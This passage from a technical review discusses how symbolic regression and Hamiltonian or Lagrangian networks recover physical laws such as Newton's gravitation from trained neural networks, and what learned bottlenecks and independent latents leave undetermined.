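$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{1}{C_2 + C_3M_i}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}} .$$

With refitted constants, the formula found by symbolic regression had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-made formula and 0.421 for a constant guess. A second version, which uses the halos' speeds instead of their masses, had an error of 0.120. It could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses.

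The refitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, which makes a neighbour's weight nearly constant up to a certain radius and nearly zero beyond it. A neighbour 10% inside that radius gets about 90% of the full weight, and one 10% outside gets about 13%. Cranmer and colleagues explain the sum by saying that nearer halos should have more influence, but these weights suggest something simpler. The new formula is close to the hand-made one, which also adds up the mass inside a sphere. But the new formula fits the radius, counts each neighbour by $C_4 + M_j$ instead of its mass alone, and corrects for the halo's own mass differently. It also has seven adjustable constants, where the hand-made formula has three. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the fitted radius. Fitting the radius in the hand-made formula too would be an easy way to find out.

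A further test concerned halos unlike those in the training data. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20%, those with $\delta > 1$, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form. They fitted its constants without the dense halos and then compared it with the network:

| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the dense halos |
|---|---|---|
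| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula predicts ordinary halos less accurately than the network does, but it is much more accurate on the unfamiliar halos in dense regions. So the network had learned something about ordinary halos that the formula leaves out and that didn't carry over to dense regions. This is good evidence for the formula, because neither the search nor the fit used the dense halos. But it is one test on one simulation, and the paper gives no figure for the hand-made formula on the same halos. A short formula with a sensible shape might extrapolate well whether or not it came from a network.

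### The solar system with unknown masses

Most work of this kind relies on simulations. Jespersen's survey of graph networks in astrophysics found that only one in six articles outside instrumentation applied them to real data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) took their trajectories from HORIZONS, a NASA service that lists the positions of bodies in the solar system. They used the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at 30-minute intervals. They trained the network on the 30 years from 1980, about one orbit of Saturn, and tested it on the next three.

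The data they call observations are positions computed from measurements. To make an ephemeris such as HORIZONS, astronomers fit a model of gravitational motion to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, then calculate where each body was. The trajectories therefore already follow the law of gravity, apart from small relativistic corrections. They are still harder to learn from than the toy simulations because the forces range over many orders of magnitude, the smaller bodies are missing, and the network doesn't receive any masses.

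Lemos and colleagues built in a good deal of mechanics:

- **Position and orientation.** The network receives only the displacements between bodies, so its predictions can't depend on where the solar system is. During training they also rotated the whole system at random, which encourages predictions that don't depend on orientation but doesn't guarantee them.
- **Newton's third law.** The network computes one message for each pair of bodies and gives the other body the same message with its sign reversed.
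- **Newton's second law.** There is no node network. The acceleration of a body is its summed message divided by a single number $\mu_i$, which belongs to that body and stays the same throughout.

The network's design does not specify how the force depends on distance or on the numbers $\mu_i$. Training adjusts the message function and the 31 numbers together, so the network learns the masses along with the force.

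Dividing by $\mu_i$ isn't enough to make it a mass. Without the third law, each body could have its own scale: a network could double $\mu_i$ for Venus, double every message that Venus receives, and predict the same acceleration. With the third law, doubling those messages also doubles the reactions on the other bodies, which would then accelerate wrongly unless their numbers doubled too. The same thing follows from adding up all the predicted accelerations $\hat a_i$, each multiplied by its number:

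$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\hat a_i = \sum_i\sum_{j\ne i} e_{ij} = 0 ,$$

because the messages $e_{ij}$ and $e_{ji}$ cancel in pairs. This is conservation of momentum. If the predicted accelerations are right at all times, the numbers $\mu_i$ have to satisfy this equation at all times, and in general only the true masses and their common multiples do.

The trajectories determine the masses only up to a common factor. Take two bodies with masses 2 and 3 at a distance of 1, with a gravitational constant of 1. The force is 6 and the accelerations are 3 and 2. If the network doubles both masses and the force, the accelerations are still $12/4 = 3$ and $12/6 = 2$. The product of the masses is now 24, so the network's gravitational constant has to be ½. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's mass at 1, so all other masses are in units of the Sun's.

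After training, the network's accelerations had a squared relative error of about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5%. The search program then received 500 recorded pairs, with displacements, distances and the *learned* masses as inputs and the messages as outputs. It tested over a hundred million formulas made from the four arithmetic operations, and the one with the best score was

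$$\vec F = -\frac{G\,\mu_1\mu_2}{r^3}\,\vec r ,$$

Newton's law of gravitation.

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the message network with the formula and refitted the masses and the constant $G$, which cut the average error to 1.6%. Unlike a fixed formula, a flexible network can compensate for a wrong mass by slightly changing the force.

The remaining errors are mostly in the masses of bodies that hardly affect the others. In Newton's law, a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's effect on other bodies. Phoebe, a small moon of Saturn, contributes less than a ten-millionth as much to the momentum equation as Saturn does, so even a small error in Saturn's acceleration obscures its contribution. Mercury and Venus have no moons from which to infer their masses. Across all bodies, the correlation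 between a body's gravitational influence and the error in its mass was −0.64 before refitting and −0.87 afterwards (on logarithmic scales).

The result is impressive, but assuming the two laws of motion greatly narrowed the problem, to finding the force between two bodies as a function of distance and two unknown numbers. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was possible only with these assumptions, and they describe the method as a tool for parts of a scientist's work. They also regard the formulas on the search program's list as candidates for further testing and don't claim that the best-scoring one is always right.

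### Distillation in chemistry, fluids and chaotic systems

By 2026 several groups had turned the procedure into general tools and applied it to systems that may not have a short law.

In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) added an automatic search for the layout of the graph network, then fitted formulas layer by layer and removed the terms that mattered least. One of their tasks was to predict how strongly complex molecules bind to metal surfaces. Before the last round of compression, the distilled model had 801 coefficients and linear terms. Compressing it to a formula with two main terms raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66 electronvolts. Direct symbolic regression, which used features averaged over the whole molecule and surface and no graph network, had an error of 0.69 electronvolts. For the energy released when small molecules dissolve in water, the compact formula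 had an error of 1.81 kcal/mol, compared with 1.87 for direct symbolic regression.

In these two cases the readable formula is hardly better than one that needs no network, and the accurate version is too long to read. For gravity, by contrast, a short formula reproduced the messages almost perfectly. A large loss of accuracy when the formula is shortened suggests that the network hasn't learned a short law, perhaps because there isn't one in the variables provided. Yao and colleagues also point out that a distilled formula can't contain a relationship that the network couldn't represent, such as one that depends on the angles between bonds when the network has no access to them.

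In *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) treat measurement points in fluids and waves as the nodes of a graph. The equations for these systems contain spatial derivatives, but computing derivatives from noisy measurements amplifies the noise, so their network learns from the differences between neighbouring points instead. Its messages have only one or two components. They then fit one formula to the message function and another to the function that updates each point. They report that the method recovered "meaningful governing relations or solution forms" for the wave equation, the convection–diffusion equation and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that it tolerated noise and sparse data better than the methods they compared it with. A governing relation is more useful than a solution because it applies to every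 flow of its kind, while a solution describes one particular flow. The search can return either because its permitted inputs include position and time.

SymTorch, Tan and colleagues' software, also automates the replacement step by putting the formulas into the running model, which can then continue training around them. Fitting the message functions in their particle experiment took about ten minutes on a laptop chip.

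They also tested it on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic and trace out two lobes. They hid the three variables by converting them to ten measurements with a random linear map. Then they trained a model with a linear encoder to three latents, a small network that predicts how the latents change, and a linear decoder. When they replaced the small network with formulas, the mean squared error on data from the training trajectory rose from 8.2 to 15.7, and further training of the encoder and decoder reduced it to 12.7. All three errors are small compared with the variance of the data, which is about 8,600. But on 200 new trajectories, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original model.

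The recovered formulas aren't the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the encoder's freedom to choose any linear mixture of the three variables as its coordinates. That freedom can't fully explain the difference, because two of the three formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates can't turn those into products of three. The formulas have the wrong form, but they are good approximations and still produce the two lobes.

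### What a recovered formula proves

A recovered formula approximates part of the network on the sampled inputs. For the $1/r$ force, the approximation is extremely good. Because every message passes through this part, the approximation covers everything the network receives from the other bodies, provided the remaining components have formulas too. The formula is not evidence of how the network behaves outside the sampled range, and the message function may behave quite differently for bodies closer together than any in the training data.

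Putting the formula into the model is a stronger test. It is a kind of intervention that replaces every message the network computed with the value the formula gives. If the predictions stay as accurate as before, whatever the formula left out didn't matter to them. This tests the original network only if the other parts stay unchanged. Once the experimenter refits the constants or trains the rest of the model further, the other parts adapt to the formula, and good predictions then show that the formula suits the data. In the Lorenz experiment, therefore, only the error of 15.7, and not the 12.7 after further training, is evidence about what the small network computed. Similarly, the 9.1% error in the planetary masses describes what the network learned, while the 1.6% error describes what Newton's law gives when fitted to the same orbits.

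In several of these experiments, the formula also predicted better than the network it came from. In the solar-system study, the network's orbits drifted away from the true ones after a few months, while Newton's law with the refitted masses was as accurate over the three test years as it is with the correct masses. This strongly supports the formula as a description of the planets, but it also proves that the network was computing something slightly different. Lemos and colleagues describe the law "implicitly learned by the neural network" as equivalent to Newton's, but the equivalence is approximate and limited to distances like those in the training data.

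A formula also explains only as much as its variables do. Tan and colleagues replaced layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with formulas. They first used principal component analysis to compress each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight. Replacing one of the 28 layers made the model 2.4% faster and raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 0.44. Nearly all of that increase came from the compression rather than the formulas. The model can therefore run with a formula in place of a layer, so the experiment succeeds by the standard of substitution. But the 32 inputs are statistical mixtures of activations with no known meaning, whereas the inputs to the gravity formula were masses and distances.

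## Hamiltonian networks: one scalar whose derivatives give the motion

Most of the forces that Cranmer and colleagues simulated come from an energy. A stretched spring, for example, pulls its ends together because its energy falls as it shortens. In the nineteenth century, William Hamilton showed that a single function of all the positions and momenta determines how such a system moves. (A body's momentum is usually its mass times its velocity.) This function, the Hamiltonian, usually equals the total energy. Greydanus and colleagues built a network that learns such a function and can predict motion only by differentiating it.

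### From coordinates to motion

Let $q$ stand for the positions and $p$ for the momenta. Hamilton's equations are

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

A Hamiltonian network applies them as follows:

1. An ordinary network takes $q$ and $p$ and outputs one number, $H_\theta(q, p)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
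2. Automatic differentiation, which training normally uses to find how the loss depends on the weights, finds how $H_\theta$ changes with each input.
3. Hamilton's equations turn these derivatives into predicted rates of change.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted rates closer to the observed ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial p} - \frac{dq}{dt}\right\| + \left\|\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial q} + \frac{dp}{dt}\right\| .$$

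The training data contain positions, momenta and their rates of change, but no energies. A numerical solver integrates the predicted rates from a starting state to predict a whole trajectory. The baseline is a network of the same size that outputs the rates directly.

The scalar constrains the whole pattern of motion, because the rates of change at all states have to be derivatives of one function. This is a different kind of bottleneck from SciNet's latents. Two observations with the same latents get the same answer, whereas two states with the same energy can move differently. For example, a mass on a spring has the same energy at full stretch, where it is momentarily at rest, as in the middle, where it moves fastest. Adding 100 to every value of $H_\theta$ would not change any prediction, because predictions use only its derivatives.

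To intervene on the energy, an experimenter has to move the state in a direction that raises the scalar. Greydanus and colleagues did this with a simulated pendulum, which then kept swinging at a higher energy, much as it would after a push.

### The scalar stays constant whatever the network has learned

The proof takes two lines. The first is the chain rule, and the second substitutes Hamilton's equations:

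$$\frac{dH_\theta}{dt} = \frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{dq}{dt} + \frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{dp}{dt}$$

$$= \frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial q} = 0 .$$

Neither line depends on the data, so a network with random weights conserves its meaningless scalar as exactly as a trained network conserves its own, apart from the solver's rounding errors.

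For a mass on a spring, with the mass and spring constant both set to 1, the Hamiltonian is $H = \tfrac12 q^2 + \tfrac12 p^2$. At $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.8$, the energy is $0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5$. Hamilton's equations give $dq/dt = 0.8$ and $dp/dt = -0.6$, so the energy changes at a rate of $0.6 \cdot 0.8 + 0.8 \cdot (-0.6) = 0$. The state moves around a circle of radius 1 in the plane of $q$ and $p$.

Now suppose that the baseline makes a small error and predicts

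$$\frac{dq}{dt} = p - 0.01q, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -q - 0.01p .$$

The error is never larger than 0.01 on this circle, but it always points inward, so the energy falls from 0.5 to 0.44 after one oscillation and to 0.14 after ten. A Hamiltonian network can't make this error, because the first equation would require $\partial^2 H/\partial q\,\partial p$ to be $-0.01$ and the second would require it to be $+0.01$.

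The network can make other errors of the same size. If it learns $\tfrac12 p^2 + 0.505\,q^2$, it predicts that a mass starting at rest at $q = 1$ oscillates forever, with a true energy that varies only between 0.5 and 0.505. But the predicted oscillation is 0.5% too fast. After 100 oscillations it is half a cycle ahead, so the network puts the mass on the wrong side of its equilibrium position.

### When the scalar is the energy

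If the inputs are the true positions and momenta and the network predicts every rate of change exactly, then $H_\theta$ and the true Hamiltonian have the same derivatives everywhere, so they differ only by a constant on any connected region of states. This fixes even the scale of $H_\theta$, a much stronger result than for SciNet's latents or the graph networks' messages, which could still be mixed linearly.

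Greydanus and colleagues write that their learned scalar differs from the energy "by a constant factor", but their explanation, that a cat's potential energy depends on which floor we measure its height from, describes a constant offset. A network whose scalar was twice the energy would predict that everything moves twice as fast.

The result is less secure for approximate fits. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) points out that training compares only derivatives, and that small errors in the derivatives can add up to a large error in the function. It concludes that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the network approximately conserves the *true* energy.

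That seems too pessimistic for a system that stays in a limited region. If the derivatives are wrong by at most 0.01 everywhere in the region, the error in the energy difference between two states is at most 0.01 times the distance between them. For the spring above, the bound is about 0.02, however long the simulation runs. The warning does apply when a simulation reaches states far from its starting point or outside the range of the training data.

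### Five experiments

Greydanus and colleagues tested the design on five systems. For the ideal spring and the ideal pendulum, they trained on 25 simulated trajectories of 30 noisy observations each. The table gives the prediction loss on test data and the mean squared error in energy along trajectories the network simulates. Values are in thousandths, except for the two-body system, where they are in millionths.

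| System | Test loss: baseline | Test loss: Hamiltonian | Energy error: baseline | Energy error: Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies | 30 | 2.8 | 63,000 | 39 |
| Pendulum from pixels | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The networks' test losses are nearly equal on the spring, ideal pendulum and pixel tasks, so the loss doesn't indicate which network will conserve energy. But their energy errors differ by a factor of about 450 on the spring task, 60 on the pixel task and 1,600 on the two-body task.

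The two pendulums in the middle of the table don't fit so well with the paper's summary that Hamiltonian networks reached similar losses and "dramatically outperformed" the baseline on energy. On the real pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's loss was almost three times the baseline's. On the ideal pendulum, its energy error was only about 40% lower than the baseline's. Its error of 25 thousandths corresponds to a typical energy error of 0.16, for a pendulum with an energy between 1.3 and 2.3. The network conserved its scalar throughout, but the scalar evidently wasn't very close to the energy.

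An appendix tests both networks on a three-body system, whose motion is chaotic. Both predicted the motion poorly, and the Hamiltonian network's test loss was no better than the baseline's (0.49 against 0.38, with an uncertainty larger than the difference). Its energy error was about 2,600 times smaller, so judging the networks by energy alone would badly overrate the Hamiltonian one.

### Which part of the structure improves the predictions

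Greydanus and colleagues attributed the better simulations to conservation. Gruver and colleagues tested this explanation on chains of pendulums. Some chains had rigid links and were described by angles, while others had springs for links and were described by Cartesian coordinates. The comparison model was a neural ODE, which works like the baseline above but is trained on whole trajectories.

They first compared energy errors with trajectory errors. The Hamiltonian networks had smaller errors of both kinds, but among models with equally accurate trajectories, they conserved the true energy no better. This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Losing energy is one way a trajectory goes wrong, so holding the trajectory error fixed removes part of the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

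Their next experiment is more direct. A set of rates $F$ comes from some Hamiltonian exactly when its matrix of derivatives, $DF$, satisfies a symmetry condition:

$$(J\,DF)^\top = J\,DF, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ -I & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One can therefore penalise violations of this condition in training without changing the neural ODE's design. Gruver and colleagues found that the penalty gave no real benefit in simulations 20 times as long as the training trajectories, even when the trained model closely satisfied the condition.

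Second-order structure did help. It builds in the rule that position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, so the network learns only the acceleration. With this one change, neural ODEs matched Hamiltonian networks on the spring-linked chains. Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage on the rigid chains. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the coordinates, because the energy of a chain written in angles is a much shorter expression than the accelerations and so is easier to learn.

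This account doesn't cover the original experiments, though. Gruver and colleagues used a later version of the Hamiltonian network, which has second-order structure because it writes the energy as

$$H = \tfrac12\, p^\top M(q)^{-1} p + V(q),$$

with separate networks for the masses $M$ and the potential energy $V$. The network of Greydanus and colleagues has no such split, and neither does its baseline, so second-order structure can't be the reason why one had an energy error 450 times smaller on the spring.

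A second-order model with no energy function can predict as well as a Hamiltonian network, so accurate predictions from a Hamiltonian network are weak evidence that the system has a Hamiltonian. The energy function is still useful for recovering physics because we know where to look for the energy, which we don't with the second-order model.

### A pendulum with friction

The Hamiltonian network's built-in assumption that energy is conserved is false for the real pendulum. Greydanus and colleagues trained the network on the first four-fifths of a single trajectory, recorded in an earlier experiment by Schmidt and Lipson, and tested it on the rest. Friction slowly drained the pendulum's energy, but the network's simulation roughly conserved it. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the design.

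We can work out what such a network learns from a spring with slight friction:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -q - 0.02p .$$

These rates are the sum of two parts:

$$(p + 0.01q,\; -q - 0.01p) \quad\text{and}\quad (-0.01q,\; -0.01p).$$

The left-hand part comes from the Hamiltonian $\tfrac12 q^2 + \tfrac12 p^2 + 0.01\,qp$. The right-hand part is the same kind of inward drift that the baseline wrongly produced in the frictionless example. The Hamiltonian structure still rules out this drift, even though the drift is now real. If the data cover all directions in the plane of $q$ and $p$ evenly, the Hamiltonian with the smallest squared error gives exactly the left-hand part. The network therefore misses the loss of energy and also learns a slightly wrong energy, with a spurious term $0.01\,qp$ that absorbs half of the friction.

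The guarantee still holds here. Every prediction depends on the scalar, and the scalar stays constant, but no quantity in the real pendulum stays constant in that way. The network still predicted the real pendulum's energy more accurately than the baseline did, with an error of 14 against 390. Presumably the pendulum lost so little energy during the test that assuming no loss caused less error than the baseline made. So you can't tell from a good energy score whether a quantity is conserved or only changes slowly.

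The usual remedy is to learn the friction separately. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics*, a survey of these models, describe a dissipative version with a second learned scalar, $D$:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial q}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial p}.$$

This can fit the spring with friction exactly, but in more than one way. One solution is the true energy with $D = -0.01\,p^2$, and another is the true energy plus a spurious term $0.01\,qp$, with $D = -0.005\,(q^2 + p^2)$. Both give the same motion from every starting state, so the energy is no longer identifiable, even with the true positions and momenta as inputs.

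*Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues, 2026) uses a more restrictive form, in which friction acts only on the momentum and is proportional to the velocity. This excludes the second solution in the spring example, because the equation for $dq/dt$ contains no friction and so fixes how the energy depends on momentum. The equation for $dp/dt$ then determines the rest.

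Walking robots violate the assumptions of a Hamiltonian network more severely than friction does. Gruver and colleagues also trained models on simulated walking robots, whose motors add energy and whose feet hit the ground. The Hamiltonian networks had trouble fitting even the training data and did worse than plain neural ODEs, while the second-order model did best.

### When the network has to find its own coordinates

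In the pixel experiment, the model received images of a pendulum instead of its position and momentum. An encoder compressed two successive 28-by-28-pixel frames into two latents, $z_q$ and $z_p$. It needed two frames because a single frame would not show the velocity. The Hamiltonian network predicted how the latents change, and a decoder turned them back into images.

Training used the Hamiltonian loss, a loss for reconstructing the images, and an extra term:

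$$\left\| z_p^t - (z_q^t - z_q^{t+1}) \right\| .$$

Greydanus and colleagues added this term because Hamilton's equations don't hold in arbitrary coordinates. Suppose that an encoder stored a spring's position $q$ and the cube of its momentum, $y = p^3$. Then $dq/dt = y^{1/3}$ and $dy/dt = -3q\,y^{2/3}$, and no function of $q$ and $y$ has the derivatives that Hamilton's equations would require. The extra term encourages the second latent to behave like the rate of change of the first, as momentum does for position. (With the difference in the printed order, $z_p$ would be minus that rate, which would also turn the energy upside down. The text makes the intention clear.)

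The trained network simulated hundreds of frames accurately, and its latent space looked much like the true plane of position and momentum. But its scalar need not be the energy. Let $E$ be the true energy of the spring, $\tfrac12(q^2 + p^2)$, and consider these encoders, which all satisfy Hamilton's equations and keep the second latent equal to the first one's rate of change:

- If the latents are $2q$ and $2p$, the scalar is $4E$.
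- If the latents are $q$ and $p$, each multiplied by the amplitude $\sqrt{q^2 + p^2}$, the scalar is $2E^2$. Doubling the energy then quadruples the scalar.
- If there are two separate springs and the encoder doubles only the latents of the first, the scalar is $4E_1 + E_2$. Two states with the same total energy can now have different scalars.

The scalar still ranks states by their energy when the system has one spring, but not when it has two. We could not detect this failure from the network's predictions.

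Friedl and colleagues have a method that restores the energy, although they developed it to model large systems by compressing them first. They say that Hamiltonian networks have mostly been limited to systems with two to five dimensions. Their data contain true positions and momenta. The encoder learns to compress only the positions, and a formula computes the compressed momenta using the decoder's derivatives. If the encoder doubles a position, the formula halves the momentum. Position and momentum can therefore no longer be rescaled independently, so the spring's scalar in these coordinates is $E$ again, up to a constant. The energy is identifiable here, although the individual latents are not, because the coordinates remain arbitrary.

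One of their tests was a pendulum system with 15 positions that three numbers can describe approximately. Over a quarter of a second, their network's relative error in position averaged 0.17. A Hamiltonian network that worked directly on all 15 positions had an error of 0.53 and gave no stable long-term predictions. A network given the three underlying coordinates, which nobody would have in practice, had an error of 0.12. They also modelled a falling cloth with 600 positions using 6 or 10 latent ones. For the cloth, they learned the friction separately and supplied the measured contact forces as an input.

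Their results also give a reason for caution about interpreting the separate terms of a learned energy. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) recommends making the energy a sum of one term that depends only on momentum and one that depends only on position, to recover the kinetic and potential energies. This works with true coordinates and an exact fit, because each term is then fixed up to a constant. But Friedl and colleagues also modelled 90 interacting vortices, whose energy doesn't split this way, and their network predicted better when they imposed the split on the latents. They suggest that the encoder found coordinates in which the energy does split. The "kinetic energy" in such coordinates doesn't correspond to anything a physicist would call kinetic energy.

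### When nobody has measured the momenta

Cameras and telescopes record positions. We can estimate velocities from successive positions, but converting them to momenta requires the masses and, for linked bodies, the positions as well.

Lagrangian networks avoid the conversion. They learn a scalar $L(q, \dot q)$ of position and velocity, the Lagrangian, which in mechanics is usually the kinetic energy *minus* the potential energy. For one coordinate, the acceleration is

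$$\ddot q = \frac{\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial q} - \dot q\,\dfrac{\partial^2 L}{\partial q\,\partial \dot q}}{\dfrac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \dot q^2}} .$$

We can then compute the momentum, $p = \partial L/\partial \dot q$, and the energy, $\dot q\,p - L$, from the learned function. Gruver and colleagues regard Lagrangian networks as sharing the structure and biases of Hamiltonian ones, but the energy they learn is less certain. Doubling $L$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction that gives the accelerations, so the accelerations stay the same while the energy doubles. Even a perfect fit therefore doesn't determine the scale of the energy, just as the orbits in the solar-system study didn't determine the scale of the masses.

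*Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler solution, keeping the Hamiltonian network but feeding it estimated velocities instead of momenta. The network's energy errors on spring, pendulum, two-body and three-body systems were 2 to about 1,000 times smaller than a baseline's.

They offer a proof that the substitution is valid whenever velocity determines momentum and the reverse, but later concede that a rigorous derivation is lacking for most realistic systems. The concession is nearer the truth. Their training loss requires

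$$\dot q = \frac{\partial \tilde H}{\partial \dot q}, \qquad \ddot q = -\frac{\partial \tilde H}{\partial q}.$$

The left-hand equation forces $\tilde H = \tfrac12 \dot q^2 + f(q)$, so the right-hand equation makes acceleration depend on position alone. A double pendulum's accelerations also depend on its velocities, so this network can't fit a double pendulum exactly. In the spring and pendulum experiments, the masses and lengths were set to 1, which made momentum equal to velocity, so the network's success there doesn't test the substitution of velocity for momentum.

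### Energies for pairs of bodies

A single scalar for a whole system is hard to turn into a formula when there are many bodies, since it depends on all their positions and momenta at once. Cranmer and colleagues divided it up in what they call a flattened Hamiltonian graph network:

$$H = \sum_i H_{\text{self}}(v_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} H_{\text{pair}}(v_i, v_j).$$

In this graph network, one small network computes an energy for each body and another computes an energy for each pair. Each message is a single number, so no penalty is needed to keep it short. Applying Hamilton's equations to the sum of these energies gives the motion.

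The flattened network's accuracy relative to the graph networks with L1-penalised messages varied a good deal. In three dimensions, its loss was nine times lower for springs but almost four times higher for charges. The paper describes the accuracy of the two approaches as comparable.

The motion determines the total energy but not how it is divided between single-body and pair terms. In a system of four bodies, for instance, each body belongs to three pairs, so the pair network could assign a third of the body's kinetic energy to each pair and leave $H_{\text{self}}$ at zero. Cranmer and colleagues therefore penalized the pair energies to make them less likely to include terms that belong to single bodies.

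For charged particles, the formula search on the pair energies returned

$$H_{\text{pair}} \approx \frac{0.0019\,q_1q_2}{r} - 0.0112 - 0.00143\,q_1 - 0.00112\,q_1q_2 ,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are now the charges. The leading term has the form of the true potential. The other terms depend only on the charges, which never change, so their derivatives with respect to position and momentum are zero and they have no effect on the motion.

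These harmless terms can be larger in magnitude than the leading term. For two positive charges, they add up to $-0.0138$ at every distance, while the leading term is only $0.0019$ at a distance of 1. They also differ between pairs of like and unlike charges. All this would show up as error in a linear fit of the pair energies to the true potential, like the fit that Cranmer and colleagues used for the forces. They point this out, and so rely on the formula search.

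The strength of the potential is harder to explain. Cranmer and colleagues expected only the form $a\,q_1q_2/r$, with any constant $a$. But if the network receives true momenta and has to match the simulated accelerations, those accelerations determine $a$. The simulated potential was $q_1q_2/r$, and a potential hundreds of times weaker would produce accelerations hundreds of times too small. The small constant could come from a change of units, for example if the network learned the change per simulation step, since each step was 0.001 for charges. Without knowing the units, we can say that the network recovered how the energy depends on charge and distance, but not whether it recovered the strength of the interaction.

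## What a bottleneck leaves undetermined

The quantity that passes through a bottleneck need not be the physical variable. The pair energies that Cranmer and colleagues' network learned gave the right motion, but they contained terms that physicists would not include in a potential. SciNet's planetary latents were linear mixes of the two angles, and graph-network messages could be forces or accelerations, depending on how the node function treated the receiver. A network can store the variable in other coordinates, and information can also bypass the bottleneck or pass through it alongside the variable.

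### Independent latents are not unique

SciNet's KL penalty pushes the latents toward statistical independence, which is meant to make them match separate physical parameters. Independent component analysis (ICA) studies when independence is enough to recover the underlying variables. It assumes that the observations $x = f(z)$ come from independent sources $z$ through an unknown invertible function $f$, and it tries to recover $z$ from $x$ alone. If $f$ is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources can be recovered up to order and scale, a result that *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) credits to Comon. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that for nonlinear $f$ infinitely many solutions have independent components, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from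 that result.

The particle at constant speed is a simple example. Suppose $x_0$ and $v$ are independent across runs, and we measure the position at time 0, which is $x_0$, and at time 1, which is $x_0 + v$. We can build two latents from ranks, starting with either measurement. The first latent is the share of runs with a smaller value of that measurement. The second is the same share for the other measurement, counted only among runs with the same value of the first measurement. The second latent is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first measurement was, so the two latents are independent.

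If we start with the position at time 0, the latents are relabellings of $x_0$ and $v$. If we start with the position at time 1, one latent is a relabelling of $x_0 + v$ and the other depends on both $x_0$ and $v$. A decoder can answer every question from either pair of latents. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this construction gives independent components even when the true sources were not independent, so finding independent latents is very weak evidence that they are the sources.

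### Rotating two Gaussian latents

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and spread 1, which is the target of SciNet's KL penalty. Rotate them by any angle $\alpha$:

$$u_1 = z_1\cos\alpha - z_2\sin\alpha, \qquad u_2 = z_1\sin\alpha + z_2\cos\alpha .$$

Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uncorrelated, the covariance of the new latents is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_1u_2] = \sin\alpha\cos\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z_1^2] - \mathbb{E}[z_2^2]\big) = 0 .$$

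The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, and each again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder that rotates them back before doing the original calculation makes the same predictions. If $z_1$ is a spring's stiffness and $z_2$ is its damping, both in standardised units, then after a 45° rotation, raising $u_2$ by 1 raises stiffness and damping by 0.71 each.

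Choosing another distribution for the latents doesn't help. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. One such map converts each latent to a normal variable by its rank, rotates the results, and converts back. For example, if two latents are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values 0.9 and 0.5 in some run, their normal values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45° gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Across all runs, the new latents are independent and uniform, like the old ones. Since they also reproduce the observations exactly, even unlimited data would not favour either pair, as *A Commentary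 on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses.

The theorem is about models of unlabelled data, whereas SciNet answers questions. This difference doesn't matter here, because SciNet's decoder could undo the map before answering.

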